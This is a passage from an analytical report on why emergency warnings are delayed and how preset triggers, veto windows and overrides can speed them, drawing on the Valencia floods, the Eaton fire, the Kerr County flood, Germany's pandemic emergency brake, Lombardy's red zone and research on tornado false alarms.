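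The timeline gives the critics a stronger argument than either statement does. Citygate measured the order against the main fire front, but houses in west Altadena burned before the front arrived, so an order that came before the front could still come too late for the people embers reached first. Inspectors have confirmed that a building west of Lake Avenue was on fire at 12:55 am, two and a half hours before the order. By 2 am, radio reports described embers landing deeper in Altadena. Citygate attributes the reports of fire before 1 am mainly to fallen power lines. That may well be correct, but residents of a burning street need a warning whatever started the fire.

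In the commanders' defence, none of this was clear to them at 1 am. They had sent crews to the east, where the fire was then spreading, and had no view from the air. Uncertainty about a fire's direction is still a reason to warn more widely, because telling people to get ready disrupts their lives far less than ordering them to leave. The Los Angeles Times reported that the county had not consistently warned neighbourhoods next to those under evacuation orders.

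The dispute is unresolved. Los Angeles County's *Eaton & Palisades Fires After-Action Reviews and Reports* lists reviews by the governor's office and the state auditor, and an investigation by California's attorney general. Residents had asked the attorney general to examine whether the late warnings violated civil rights. Citygate found no evidence of bias by race, age or income.

### Kerr County, July 2025

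In the early hours of 4 July 2025, a flash flood on the Guadalupe River killed more than 100 people in Kerr County, Texas, many of them children at a summer camp. The National Weather Service issued a flash flood warning at 1:14 am and raised it to an emergency at 4:03 am. Its forecasters can send such warnings to phones without a county official's approval. But many people were asleep or had no signal, and the county had no sirens along the river.

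The county also had its own phone alert system, CodeRED. At 4:22 am a firefighter asked the sheriff's dispatcher to use it to warn people near Hunt, a riverside community. The dispatcher answered that a supervisor had to approve the message. Residents reported that the first CodeRED messages reached them an hour or more later.

State legislators held a hearing in Kerrville four weeks after the flood and asked the county's leaders where they had been. The emergency management coordinator said he had been ill in bed and woke at about 5:30 am. The county judge had been outside the county, and the sheriff had been asleep until after 4 am. The people with the most authority in Kerr County were unavailable when the dispatcher took the call, whereas in Valencia the official whose approval mattered was in the room.

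Texas passed a law in September 2025 that requires flood sirens in flash-flood-prone areas of the affected counties. Sirens wake people whose phones are silent, but they remove the approval step only if a river gauge or someone on shift can start them. Comfort, a town downstream in the next county, has a siren that sounds when a creek reaches a set level, and its volunteer firefighters can also start it by hand. If a siren in Kerr County had needed the coordinator's permission, it would not have sounded before 5:30.

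### Matching the remedy to the delay

These delays have different causes, so a remedy that works for one can be useless for another. They look the same to the public, which hears nothing in each case.

| Cause of the delay | Where it appeared | Remedy that helps | Remedy that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody with authority was awake | Kerr County | Authority for whoever is on shift | More names on a list of people who are asleep |
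| Several agencies shared the decision | Eaton fire | A written rule on who decides | Faster alert software |
| Officials argued over the text | Valencia | Messages written beforehand | A named deputy |
| News from the field did not reach those deciding | Valencia, Eaton fire | A person assigned to watch, and alarms that need a reply | A time limit on approval, since nobody has proposed anything |
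| Signing brought personal risk | Possibly Valencia | Legal protection, or a rule approved in advance | A longer chain of approvals |

Giving the duty officer authority to send the alert shortens the process most, because it removes a phone call. Forecasters at the US National Weather Service have this authority, and the one on shift issued the 1:14 am warning for Kerr County. Los Angeles County has not gone as far with evacuations, but Nicchitta (2026), in *Implementing After Action Report Recommendations*, reports that its duty officers' monthly training now includes alert drills, message writing and fixing software faults. The main risk is that a junior employee makes a decision worth millions of dollars, alone and at night, and takes the blame for it. An agency can limit this by letting the duty officer send warnings and order small evacuations while a senior official decides on larger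 ones. It should also state in writing that the agency is responsible for any decision made within those limits.

One person on shift can also make a mistake. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false missile alert to phones across the state, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to those phones. The agency then began requiring two people to confirm such alerts. A second person on the same shift can check a message in seconds, which delays a warning much less than calling a minister.

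### Deputies and the line of succession

A list of deputies helps when the usual official is ill or travelling. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of three officials has a 70 per cent chance of answering a call within five minutes. If their chances are independent, at least one will answer 97 per cent of the time. But a dispatcher who calls them one after another may take 15 minutes, which is most of the time the duty officer has before the road out floods. Calling all three at once takes only five. The chances are rarely independent at 4 am, when everyone on the list is likely to be asleep, so at least one deputy should be on duty and awake.

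The rule must also specify when authority passes to a deputy. If it passes only when the leader is officially absent, someone first has to establish the absence, and a deputy may hesitate to act while the leader might still call back. A clearer rule passes authority after a fixed number of minutes without an answer. The leader and the deputy may then give contradictory orders, for example if the leader answers one minute late. Agencies can reduce that risk by treating the first order as valid until someone cancels it through the same channel.

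Settling who decides is slow, even after a disaster. Los Angeles County's sheriff approved a new evacuation procedure in October 2025 that clarifies who can issue warnings and orders. The county-wide plan that must do the same for all three agencies was still under review in August 2026, 19 months after the fire. In December 2028 an elected county executive will take charge of emergency response. That should end the dispute between agencies, but it also gives more authority to one person, who may be unreachable when the next fire starts. The county will therefore also need a rule for who takes over.

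### Default actions and veto windows

Under a veto window, a warning goes out at a set deadline unless an official stops it, so officials can't delay it by failing to answer. The agency sets the deadline by calculating the longest worthwhile review.

Kerr County, Valencia and Altadena had no veto window for warnings. In Kerr County, a five-minute window on the firefighter's request would have put a message on phones at about 4:27 am. In Valencia, the officials in the coordination centre would have had to say openly that they were stopping the alert and give a reason. They might still have vetoed it, because the minister was present and had doubts about the measure. In Altadena, a window could have shortened the 42 minutes that commanders took after the radio report, if the rule had treated that report as a request.

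The storm surge barrier on the Oosterschelde works in a similar way, since its emergency system closes the gates if the team has not. But that system measures the water itself, while a warning that goes out at a firefighter's request unless an official vetoes it depends on the request being right. A frightened caller, a wrong address or a hoax could set off an alert across a county if no official answered. Warnings should therefore go out by default only when the request comes from a known person or instrument, and they should give the mildest instruction that still protects people, such as moving uphill or upstairs.

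Officials may also come to rely on the default. An official who expects the system to send the alert anyway can let the time run out to avoid being personally responsible for the decision. That is tolerable if the agency has accepted the default in advance and takes responsibility for it, but nobody will have considered the particular case. Drills should therefore record how often officials respond as well as how quickly.

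Los Angeles County has adopted another kind of default. Whenever the fire department orders one zone to evacuate, it now also places the neighbouring zones under an evacuation warning, so nobody has to decide whether to warn each one. If any of the orders issued on the evening of 7 January covered a zone bordering Lake Avenue, this rule would have warned residents across the street hours before 3:25 am. It also means warning more people whom the fire never reaches. Because the rule is based on shared borders rather than distance, it could miss a neighbourhood two zones away where strong winds drop embers.

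Conditions that officials fix months ahead can remove even more of the decision from the night itself.

### Messages written in advance

Messages written beforehand would have helped most in Valencia. Before the flood, officials there could have agreed on the Spanish and Valencian wording and the contact details that Pradas asked for at about 7 pm, and lawyers could have settled whether the region may tell people to stay indoors. During the flood, officials would only have had to choose the hazard, the area and the instruction. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department has revised its alert templates, and its incident commanders now have standard checklists for evacuations.

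A prewritten warning can give the wrong instruction. A template for a river that rises slowly might tell people to stay at home, which could trap someone in a ground-floor flat during a flash flood. Each template needs its own instruction for the people most at risk, and agencies should test it on residents who don't work in emergency management. Agencies also need a prepared cancellation. Hawaii's agency had none in 2018, which is one reason it took so long to correct its false missile alert.

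### Protection for the person who signs

Laws can reduce the fear of blame. California's Emergency Services Act protects public bodies from claims over discretionary decisions in an emergency, so a lawsuit against a commander who orders an unnecessary evacuation is unlikely to succeed. It also makes it harder for bereaved families to get answers in court when an order comes late. A narrower rule could protect people who warn in good faith but leave those who ignore a clear warning open to claims. That would push officials towards acting, but agencies would have to accept more false alarms.

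Records protect officials too, and they show which step needs repair. Los Angeles County has drafted a worksheet for its emergency staff to record when commanders asked for an action, when the zone's status changed and when the request for a message reached the operations centre. A reviewer can use those three times to tell a slow decision from a slow relay in minutes. In Valencia, where officials left no such log, the judge has spent two years trying to establish this from witnesses.

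## Triggers agreed before the emergency

In Valencia, Altadena and Kerr County, officials were still deciding whom to warn, or who could approve the warning, when the water or fire was already moving. They could have made much of that decision months earlier by agreeing on a trigger, a measurable condition tied to an action that starts when measurements meet the condition.

The county with the failing levee might decide in spring to open its shelters and send buses to the care homes whenever the forecast chance of an overflow passes 5 per cent. Its leaders would have weeks to debate the figure with lawyers and the bus company. At 2:40 a.m. the duty officer would find the buses already on the road and could spend the remaining twenty minutes on the evacuation. People would still make the decision, but without knowing the details of the particular flood.

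### The parts of a trigger

A working trigger has six parts. Germany's "emergency brake" of 2021, which started epidemic restrictions district by district, had all of them.

| Part | What officials must settle | Germany's emergency brake |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | What to measure | New infections per 100,000 residents over seven days |
| Data source | Whose figures count | The Robert Koch Institute, the national public health institute |
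| Threshold | How high, and for how long | Above 100 on three days in a row |
| Action | What starts, and when | Contact limits, a night curfew and closures, from the second day after that |
| Exit condition | What ends the action | Below 100 on five working days in a row, and in any case 30 June 2021 |
| Override | Who may depart from the rule | States could be stricter, while exemptions needed the consent of both chambers of parliament |

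The waiting periods keep measures from switching on and off with every small change, but they also delay both the start and the end of the measures. A district that went above 100 on a Monday came under the brake on Friday, and it stayed under the brake for at least a week after its figures fell.

The choice of indicator involves a similar compromise. Hospital admissions are closer to the harm a government wants to prevent, but infections rise earlier. A rate per 100,000 residents is also volatile in small places. In a district of 50,000 people, the threshold of 100 means 50 infections a week, so ten cases in one care home raise the rate by 20.

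### Germany's emergency brake

Germany's emergency brake began as a political agreement. In February and March 2021 the chancellor and the heads of the 16 state governments agreed to reverse the reopening of shops and other venues in areas where infections rose too high. Hamburg did so in mid-March, after three days above 100 new weekly infections per 100,000 people. Many other states set their own rules, according to The Local, and Berlin kept its shops open to people with a negative test. The German parliament's research service says a federal law was introduced because the states used the brake inconsistently (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2021).

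That law took effect on 23 April 2021. It applied directly, so no state government had to issue an order once a district met the condition. Under the text quoted in a Bundestag paper, the Robert Koch Institute's published figures were the ones that counted, so a district could not rely on its own. Some measures had other thresholds. In the version sent to the Bundesrat (2021), the chamber of the states, shops could admit customers by appointment until the rate passed 150. Schools had to close at 165. In the draft, the Bundesgesundheitsministerium, the federal health ministry, argued that the existing measures, which began at 50, had not done enough to stop the rate from doubling to 100. That is a reason for stronger measures, but it does not show that they should start at 100.

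Opponents challenged the curfew and the contact limits. The court's press release, *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding curfews and contact restrictions* (2021), explains why they lost. The judges agreed that the measures seriously interfered with basic rights, including physical liberty. They also held, in *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021), that pandemic restrictions must fully meet the ordinary constitutional standards. But when scientific knowledge is tentative and such important interests are at stake, parliament needs only a tenable assessment of the evidence. The court therefore allowed parliament to tie the measures to the infection rate and set the threshold at 100.

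The form of the trigger helped the law survive. The Federal Constitutional Court gave weight to the fact that the measures applied only in districts above the threshold, ended when the rate fell, and expired everywhere after about two months. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights group, objected that a court which asks only whether a measure is justifiable will approve nearly anything in a pandemic. The objection has force for the threshold, because the ruling established that 100 was lawful but not that 150 or 70 would have been worse.

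Evidence on the brake's effect is mixed. *Night-time mobility going down 12 percentage points more with curfew imposed* (Destatis, 2021), from the federal statistics office, uses mobile phone data from the first week. Compared with 2019, movement between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. fell by 12 percentage points more in districts under curfew than in the others. People evidently obeyed the curfew, but this does not necessarily mean that infections fell.

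Schuppert, Polotzek and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of extended shutdown measures during the ´Bundesnotbremse´*, compared infections before and after 24 April, when the brake took effect. Growth had already slowed around Easter, about three weeks earlier, and had slowed more in states with strict contact rules. After the brake, infections fell steeply and at a similar pace in all 16 states. Only in Hamburg was the change at that date not significant, and Hamburg had already had a curfew and other hard restrictions for three weeks. The researchers considered vaccination and weather as other explanations, but infections also fell sharply among people aged 15 to 59, few of whom had been vaccinated, and both April and May were unusually cold.

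This pattern is consistent with the brake having worked, but the study had no comparison group without one, so it cannot separate the law's effect from that of everything else that changed in those weeks. The researchers did not compare districts at 105 with districts at 95. The two groups were probably much alike, but only districts at 105 came under the brake, so this comparison would come closer to isolating its effect.

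An earlier trigger in the state of Hesse allowed a similar comparison. Its counties usually had to impose a curfew once the rate passed 200 on three days in a row. *Measuring the effect of COVID-19-related night curfews in a bundled intervention* (de Haas, Götz and Heim, 2022) compared the 15 counties that imposed a curfew in the winter of 2020–21 with the 11 that did not. It found no significant effect on the growth of infections and concluded that curfews helped little when other restrictions were already in place.

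The study could reliably detect only a cut in daily growth of about 1.5 percentage points or more. Over the average curfew of 28 days, a cut of 1.5 points would leave infections about a third lower. The study therefore rules out a dramatic effect, but curfews could still have had a useful one.

The law expired on 30 June 2021 as planned. That November, according to Lex-Atlas, a research project on pandemic law, some regions passed 1,000 infections per 100,000 residents, and politicians shied away from another national lockdown during a change of government. The old threshold would have been a poor guide by then, because vaccination had weakened the link between infections and deaths. But parliament had not agreed on a new one, so politicians again had to decide under pressure.

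### Lombardy's week in the red zone

Italy sorted its regions into yellow, orange and red zones, with progressively stricter rules. A monitoring group reviewed the data every week, but a region changed zone only after the health minister signed an order. According to a summary by the Comune di Iglesias (2021), a Sardinian municipality, the group met on 15 January 2021 and the minister, Roberto Speranza, signed the next day. Lombardy, the region around Milan, went into the red zone, along with Sicily and the province of Bolzano. The order from the Ministero della Salute (2021) was to run from 17 to 31 January.

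A region's colour depended partly on Rt, the reproduction number at a given time, which the national health institute estimated from people with symptoms. The institute's press release on the dispute, *Lombardia, l'algoritmo è corretto e funziona in modo uguale* (Istituto Superiore di Sanità, 2021), explains how Lombardy's records distorted the estimate. The region reported many cases with a start date for symptoms but no description of them. The institute first counted these people as symptomatic, then removed them if they recovered and the description was still missing, since a person with no recorded symptoms should not have a start date for them.

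Suppose, using invented figures, that each week 1,000 people fall ill and another 500 records lack the description. The institute counts 1,500 people in the latest week but 1,000 in the earlier week, because it has already removed that week's 500 records. The epidemic appears to have grown by half even though it is flat.

Lombardy uploaded revised records on 20 January. The institute recalculated Rt at 0.88, according to an order reproduced by VareseNews (2021), and the minister moved the region back to orange. *Il documento dell'ISS che attribuisce alla Regione l'errore sulla zona rossa* (Bassani, 2021), which quotes the institute's technical note, reports that Lombardy's overall risk was still high on the new data. The change in the transmission estimate alone was enough to change the region's colour.

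Lombardy's president, Attilio Fontana, said at a press conference covered by VareseNews that the region's data had been right, that the region had never corrected them and that the algorithm was at fault. The Istituto Superiore di Sanità replied that the algorithm had not changed since April and worked the same way for every region, and that it had pointed out the missing descriptions several times. It also said that it sent each region its estimate in advance every week and treated silence as agreement, and that Lombardy had never objected.

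The institute's account is more convincing, because the estimate changed when the records did and the formula stayed the same. Its procedure was still weak, because the institute knew that one region's records were unusual and still used them to set the colour for that region of about ten million people. Treating silence as consent has the same weakness as the unanswered email about the ravine in Valencia.

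The recalculated Rt was also old, describing transmission on 30 December, 18 days before the red zone began. On 15 January, before the minister signed, Lombardy had complained that the system gave too little weight to recent data, and said that new cases had levelled off in the week of 4 to 10 January.

Confcommercio Lombardia's *zona gialla non è indolore* (2021), a statement by the region's main business association, put the cost of the mistake, which came from blank fields in a database, at €600 million. LegnanoNews (2021) quotes the association as calling this the minimum for the week of 17 to 23 January. The association was seeking compensation, and its statement does not explain the calculation. Without the error, Lombardy would still have been an orange zone that week, so the error cost only the difference between red and orange restrictions.

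### Fixed thresholds, fixed timetables and planning ahead

The German and Italian systems both reacted to the latest figures. Beregi and Parag (2025), in *Optimal algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time*, tested in simulations whether an algorithm that looks ahead would do better. They compared three ways of controlling an epidemic:

- The planning algorithm estimates the reproduction number from recent cases, simulates the next 12 to 14 days under each available measure and chooses the one with the lowest expected cost. It repeats this at every review, so it can correct its mistakes.
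- The fixed threshold starts a lockdown when reported cases pass 2,500 a day and lifts it when they fall below 1,500.
- The fixed timetable alternates 45 days of lockdown with 9 days of freedom and ignores the data.

The simulated disease resembled COVID-19, with each infected person infecting 3.5 others if nobody took precautions. Social distancing halved this to 1.75, and a full lockdown cut it to 0.7. Distancing alone could not stop the growth, and lockdown alone would keep shrinking the epidemic for longer than necessary, so the algorithm had to keep switching between measures.

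It aimed at 5,000 new infections a day, a level that hospitals could be expected to manage. Each day's cost was

δ × |I − 5,000| + cost of the measure + penalty

where I is the number of new infections and δ is 0.00026. A day of distancing cost 0.01 and a day of lockdown 0.15. The penalty was 5 on any day with more than 7,500 infections and zero otherwise. Being 577 infections away from the target thus cost as much as a day of lockdown, and a day above 7,500 cost as much as 33 of them. Someone has to choose these weights, and they shape the best policy here as they did in the lockdown models of Doyle and colleagues.

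With a week between reviews and perfect data, the algorithm kept infections close to the target. The researchers then ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of six average reporting delays, from 3.5 to 21 days, and four degrees of variation around the average. With delayed data, both the algorithm and the fixed threshold acted late and let infections peak far higher. Delay did not affect the timetable. Once the average delay reached 10.5 to 14 days, the timetable could hold the peak lower than the algorithm did, although it cost more.

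The crossing point depended on how much the delay varied. If every report takes exactly two weeks to arrive, there are no reports on the past two weeks, but if some take three days and others a month, the quick ones give an early view of what is happening. When delays varied widely, the algorithm remained worth using at every average delay the researchers tried.

Under-reporting did less damage. Beregi and Parag varied the share of infections that health services reported from 10 to 85 per cent. The algorithm outperformed the threshold at lower cost, and the timetable did best only when reporting was both very low and very erratic. They conclude that getting data faster should be the priority.

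With an average delay of 10.5 days and reporting of roughly 30 per cent, similar to the real figures for COVID-19, infections reached about five times the target with weekly reviews and about ten times with fortnightly ones. For a disease like Ebola, where one infection leads to the next after 15 days instead of 6.5, they reached about three and four times the target respectively. With a nearly constant delay of 21 days, peaks reached 100 to 1,000 times the target for COVID-19 but only four or five times for Ebola.

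The timetable's major weakness is that it depends on knowing beforehand how the disease spreads. If a new variant spreads faster, 45 days of lockdown may no longer offset 9 days without one. When the researchers raised the reproduction number from 3.5 to 4.5 partway through, the algorithm detected the change in the case counts and regained control.

The comparison somewhat favours the algorithm. The two simpler rules switched a full lockdown on and off, while the algorithm could also use distancing, which cost a fifteenth as much per day and probably accounts for some of its savings. The researchers also assumed that everyone mixes with everyone else and that people do not tire of restrictions. However, they put the algorithm at a disadvantage by giving it raw data, whereas real analysts would correct for known delays.

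The harder question for a government choosing a trigger is whether people can understand it and plan around it. A shopkeeper in Germany could look up the district's rate and see that closure was three days away. Nobody outside the ministry could do that with a simulation that is rerun every week, and a parliament would struggle to write one into a law clear enough for a court. A sensible compromise is to keep a published threshold, using the planning algorithm to choose it beforehand and to check at each review whether it still works.

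### Releasing money on a forecast

Humanitarian agencies traditionally raised funds after a flood or drought had caused hunger. In anticipatory action, they agree beforehand on the forecast that will trigger funding, what they will spend the money on and who will receive it. The United Nations Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) organises such plans with other UN agencies and pays for them from a central emergency fund. The Red Cross has a parallel system, in which national societies write early action protocols and an international emergency fund pays when the forecast meets the agreed condition.

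The triggers often have two stages, which matches the county's plan to prepare first and evacuate later. In Bangladesh, a river forecast about ten days ahead triggers preparation, and a more reliable one about five days ahead triggers the payments. In July 2020, forecasts for the Jamuna river met the condition, and the UN fund released $5.2 million before the flood peaked. The World Food Programme sent about $53 to each of some 23,000 households.

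Economists led by Ashley Pople later surveyed families in the area. Those who had received the money were 36 per cent less likely to have gone a whole day without eating during the flood, and they were still eating better three months later. The survey was not a randomised trial, so some of the difference may come from which families received the money. It also compared cash with no cash, so it does not show whether a payment before the flood helps more than the same payment two weeks after it.

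Agencies accept that some payments will turn out to be unnecessary. If a plan pays out whenever a well-calibrated forecast gives at least a 50 per cent chance of a flood, up to half the payments may be followed by no flood. Families keep the money, so a false alarm wastes much less than an unnecessary evacuation.

A trigger can do harm by failing to activate. Malawi had bought drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency whose software uses satellite rainfall data to estimate how many people a drought will affect. In the 2015–16 season, the software's estimate was too low for a payment, although about 6.5 million people needed food aid. Investigators found that many farmers had switched to a faster-growing maize than the software assumed, so the crop was vulnerable to drought at a different time. The agency recalculated and paid about $8 million, months after the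 government had declared a disaster.

### Japan's rules after a large earthquake

Japan uses preset triggers for earthquakes, which nobody can forecast with confidence. If an earthquake of magnitude 6.8 or more strikes in or near the Nankai Trough, the Japan Meteorological Agency must convene a panel of seismologists. A magnitude 7 earthquake leads to an advisory, like the one in August 2024, which asks people to check their supplies and escape routes. A magnitude 8 earthquake on the plate boundary leads to a stronger warning, and residents who could not escape a tsunami in time are then supposed to evacuate for a week.

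The rule starts a review, but the panel can still decide against an advisory, as it did after an earthquake off the coast of Miyazaki in January 2025. The experts compare a measurement with a published scale, a much narrower task than the one the Italian scientists faced in L'Aquila, where officials wanted to know whether people were safe.

Local leaders then choose the measures, which is why towns responded so differently to the 2024 advisory. Local choice suits a country where a tsunami threatens only some places. But it leaves each mayor to make the decision that a trigger is supposed to settle in advance, and towns that had not prepared for an advisory had to improvise. The advisory ends after a week. The risk of a larger earthquake declines gradually, with no clear end, so the government chose a period that people could tolerate.

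### Why governments bind themselves

A government that knows what it should do may still wait if rivals will punish it for acting. Carrozzo Magli, Bauch and colleagues (2025) modeled this problem in *Early, rapid, aggressive*, with the first COVID-19 wave around Bergamo in mind. In the model, a government chooses between strong measures, which shrink the epidemic, and mild ones, which only slow it. An opposition party supports or attacks the choice, and business lobbies always prefer mild measures.

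The outcome depends on how each party ranks health against popularity. A government that puts health first acts at once. Another government may prefer strong measures but fear criticism more. It ranks strong measures with the opposition's support first, then mild measures without criticism, strong measures under attack, and mild measures under attack. If the opposition puts health first, this government also acts at once. If the opposition always attacks strong measures, the government chooses mild ones and waits until severe illness makes the delay too damaging.

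If both parties want strong measures but care more about political advantage, neither settles on a position. The government wants to be on the same side as the opposition, and the opposition wants to be on the other side, so each has a reason to change position whenever the other does. With the researchers' payoffs, the government leans towards strong measures half the time and the opposition backs them a quarter of the time, so the two agree on strong measures in only one case out of eight.

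In the model, infections grow by about 4 per cent a day under mild measures and shrink by about 6 per cent a day under strong ones, so a week of stalemate under mild measures leaves twice as many people infected as strong measures would have. When mild measures nearly work, severe cases build up so slowly that the government puts off the switch for a long time, and the total by then can be as high as when mild measures fail badly.

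The model is purely theoretical. It assumes that strong early measures are best for society, which many opposition parties dispute, and Carrozzo Magli and colleagues write that they cannot say whether such manoeuvres caused the delay in Bergamo. They recommend that pandemic plans include agreed rules that commit parties to cooperate.

A trigger could serve as such a rule, because the parties agree on it before they know who will be in government when it fires. An opposition that voted for the threshold in a quiet year will find it awkward to attack the government for following it. But an agreement holds only as far as breaking it is politically difficult. The German states agreed to the brake in March 2021, but many ignored it within weeks, when each could blame the others. The April law held because leaving it required a vote in parliament.

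### How triggers fail

The same indicator value can mean something different when conditions change. In the spring of 2021, German schools began testing pupils more often, which revealed infections that would previously have gone uncounted. Vaccination also changed what the count meant, since 100 infections led to fewer deaths once most people over 80 were protected. A drought trigger in Malawi had the same problem with maize. Officials cannot foresee every such change, but they can set a date on which the threshold expires unless someone renews it, as the German law did.

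Bad data can push an indicator across its threshold in either direction. After Christmas 2020, one Hessian county reported a backlog of cases, and its seven-day rate rose by 209 in one day, more than the curfew threshold of 200, according to de Haas and colleagues. Waiting for three days above the threshold gives little protection, because a backlog stays in the seven-day total for a week. Software could catch the error by comparing the rate with hospital admissions or the share of positive tests, which a backlog would leave unchanged.

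People who will be adversely affected by an action may also influence the figure that triggers it. A mayor who wants to keep the shops open can send out fewer testing teams, and the reported case rate will fall while the epidemic grows. The figure can also be wrong without any dishonesty, because an understaffed health office may report late. The body that collects the figures should therefore have nothing to gain from a particular result. Lombardy both supplied the records and lived under the restrictions, although its errors worked against its own interests.

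Finally, a trigger covers only the danger its designers had in mind. Valencia's officials were watching a reservoir while a ravine flooded the towns. A trigger tied to the reservoir would have sent a timely alert to the wrong valley, and everyone in the coordination centre might have thought the system was working.

### Who may override a trigger

Because triggers fail in these ways, most need an override that lets a person start the action early or stop it. If anyone can use the override for any reason, the trigger becomes advisory, as happened with the German brake in March 2021. Without an override, a broken gauge can cause a town to be evacuated needlessly.

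Starting an action before its threshold is reached should require less authority than stopping it. A duty officer who sees water coming over the levee must not have to wait for the forecast to reach 5 per cent. Under the German law, states could keep stricter rules of their own but could not relax the federal ones. The government could create exemptions with the consent of both chambers, and on 8 May, about two weeks after the law took effect, it exempted people who had been vaccinated or had recovered. That was slow for an emergency but quick for legislation, and it corrected a flaw in the trigger. This arrangement suits actions that do little harm when they prove unnecessary. If an unnecessary action would do grave harm, as emptying a hospital would, starting it early should require as much authority as stopping it.

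Officials should write down the grounds for stopping a triggered action. Good grounds include faulty data, a changed link between the indicator and the harm, and a hazard the rule was never meant to cover. The cost of the action is a poor reason to stop it, because officials already weighed that cost when they set the threshold. Anyone who thinks they misjudged it should argue for a new threshold after the emergency.

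Whether leaders can pause a decision depends on how much time they have. According to VareseNews, Lombardy's side argued that the minister could have suspended the red zone for 48 hours to check the figures. If infections were doubling every two weeks, a two-day pause would have increased them by about 10 per cent, a modest increase in exchange for avoiding a week of mistaken closures. But the region did not upload its revised records until 20 January, so a pause that began on the 17th would have ended before they arrived. A short pause helps only if someone must deliver the missing evidence before it ends. In the county's flood, even a one-hour pause would use up the entire intervention window.

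The person who can override a trigger should be able to judge whether the measurement is sound, and should not pay for the action or profit from avoiding it. For a river gauge, that is the hydrologist on shift, who can tell a flood from a blocked sensor. For an epidemic, a body independent of the regions can judge the data, and a minister who answers to parliament can decide questions of values. Whoever overrides the trigger should record and sign the reason at the time, and the trigger should take effect again after a fixed period unless that person renews the override.

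## How false alarms and late warnings affect public trust

A warning protects only the people who act on it, whether a trigger, a program or an official starts it. The county's figure of $60 million in prevented harm assumes that all 4,000 residents leave when the duty officer tells them to. If one in five stays at home, the order prevents only about $48 million in harm. Each decision can also change how many people leave next time, because residents may doubt an order if the last evacuation was for a flood that never came or if the last flood arrived before any order did.

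When people respond less to warnings after false alarms, researchers call it the cry-wolf effect. Much of the evidence comes from tornado warnings in the United States, where the National Weather Service checks whether a tornado followed each warning. About three in four of these warnings are false alarms.

### Tornado warnings, deaths and sheltering

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings that no tornado followed. With other factors held constant, tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, roughly a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries. False alarms and the length of advance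 warning had effects of about the same size. Simmons and Sutter concluded that forecasters could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned households in 17 counties between 2008 and 2010, within weeks of a tornado or tornado warning, and asked what people had done in response. They completed 804 interviews. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. The researchers estimated that a ratio 10 percentage points higher went with 18 per cent lower odds of taking any protective action and 39 per cent lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing. Only 11 per cent of the sampled households took part, and nearly a third of those interviewed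 were over 65. Trainor and colleagues urged caution in using the result.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no cry-wolf effect in four online surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern states. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether its residents reported acting on a warning. After a false alarm, 58 per cent said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, while 38 per cent said they would second-guess it. People felt relieved and grateful after a false alarm, and no angrier than the warning had made them.

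These surveys are weak evidence that false alarms are harmless. People may tell a researcher that they will heed the next warning and then ignore it. The average respondent also lived in a county where 87 or 88 per cent of warnings had been false, and about 30 per cent of respondents lived where every warning had been false. Because so many counties had very high false alarm ratios, the surveys are a poor test of whether a much lower ratio would help.

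### Why the studies disagree

People are poor judges of how often warnings are false. Lim and colleagues' respondents estimated, on average, that 39 per cent were. In the telephone interviews, 65 per cent of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms as 1 or 2 out of 10, although in most of their areas more than half the warnings were false. After accounting for other factors, neither study found that people's impressions followed the actual proportion of false warnings.

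Studies of people's impressions of false alarms measure something different from studies of official records, and they can reach opposite conclusions. Lim and colleagues found that people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to take action, possibly because people who shelter every time are more likely to notice when no tornado comes. In a regional survey, however, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015, *False Alarms and Missed Events*) found that people who believed the warning system made many errors trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves in a hypothetical warning.

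It is unclear how the actual false alarm ratio could influence residents who don't know it. They may learn from each uneventful warning without keeping count. Places with many false alarms may also differ in other ways, such as having fewer shelters. For *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency* (2022), Demuth, Vickery and colleagues interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that killed 16 people in southern Georgia on 22 January 2017. Most of the dead lived in two manufactured-home parks without storm shelters. The survivors had followed the threat and reacted as it developed, but many had nowhere safe to go. Sheltering statistics would include such people among those who ignored a warning.

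People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define one, 41 per cent described a reasonable warning for a storm that then weakened or went elsewhere. Another 35 per cent described a warning without good cause, and some of them spoke of lies. About 7 per cent meant a test or a malfunction. When a tornado misses a neighbourhood, some residents could consider the warning a false alarm while others think they narrowly escaped.

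The reason for an error matters because it helps people judge whether to expect another. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing note from University College London's Warning Research Centre, advises that a single false alarm usually does not reduce response if the public understands why it happened. Repeated false alarms are more damaging. In Carnation, Washington, sirens meant to warn of a dam failure have sounded falsely so often that one resident would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. "I just don't trust it anymore," she told Nautilus in *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time, but nobody else came. Carnation's sirens sounded when there was no danger at all, whereas a false tornado warning usually comes with a frightening storm.

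However, the damage may not grow with every error. *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles* tested alerts that tell drivers to move over for an ambulance or fire engine. Drivers who had received a false alert moved over more slowly the next time, but two false alerts did no more harm than one.

### Fewer false alarms or better information

An experiment can vary the number of false alarms while keeping everything else the same. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had students run a road maintenance company. Each night they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the roads froze, so salting paid when the chance of frost was above 20 per cent. A computer program advised them, and the researchers varied how likely frost had to be before the program recommended salting.

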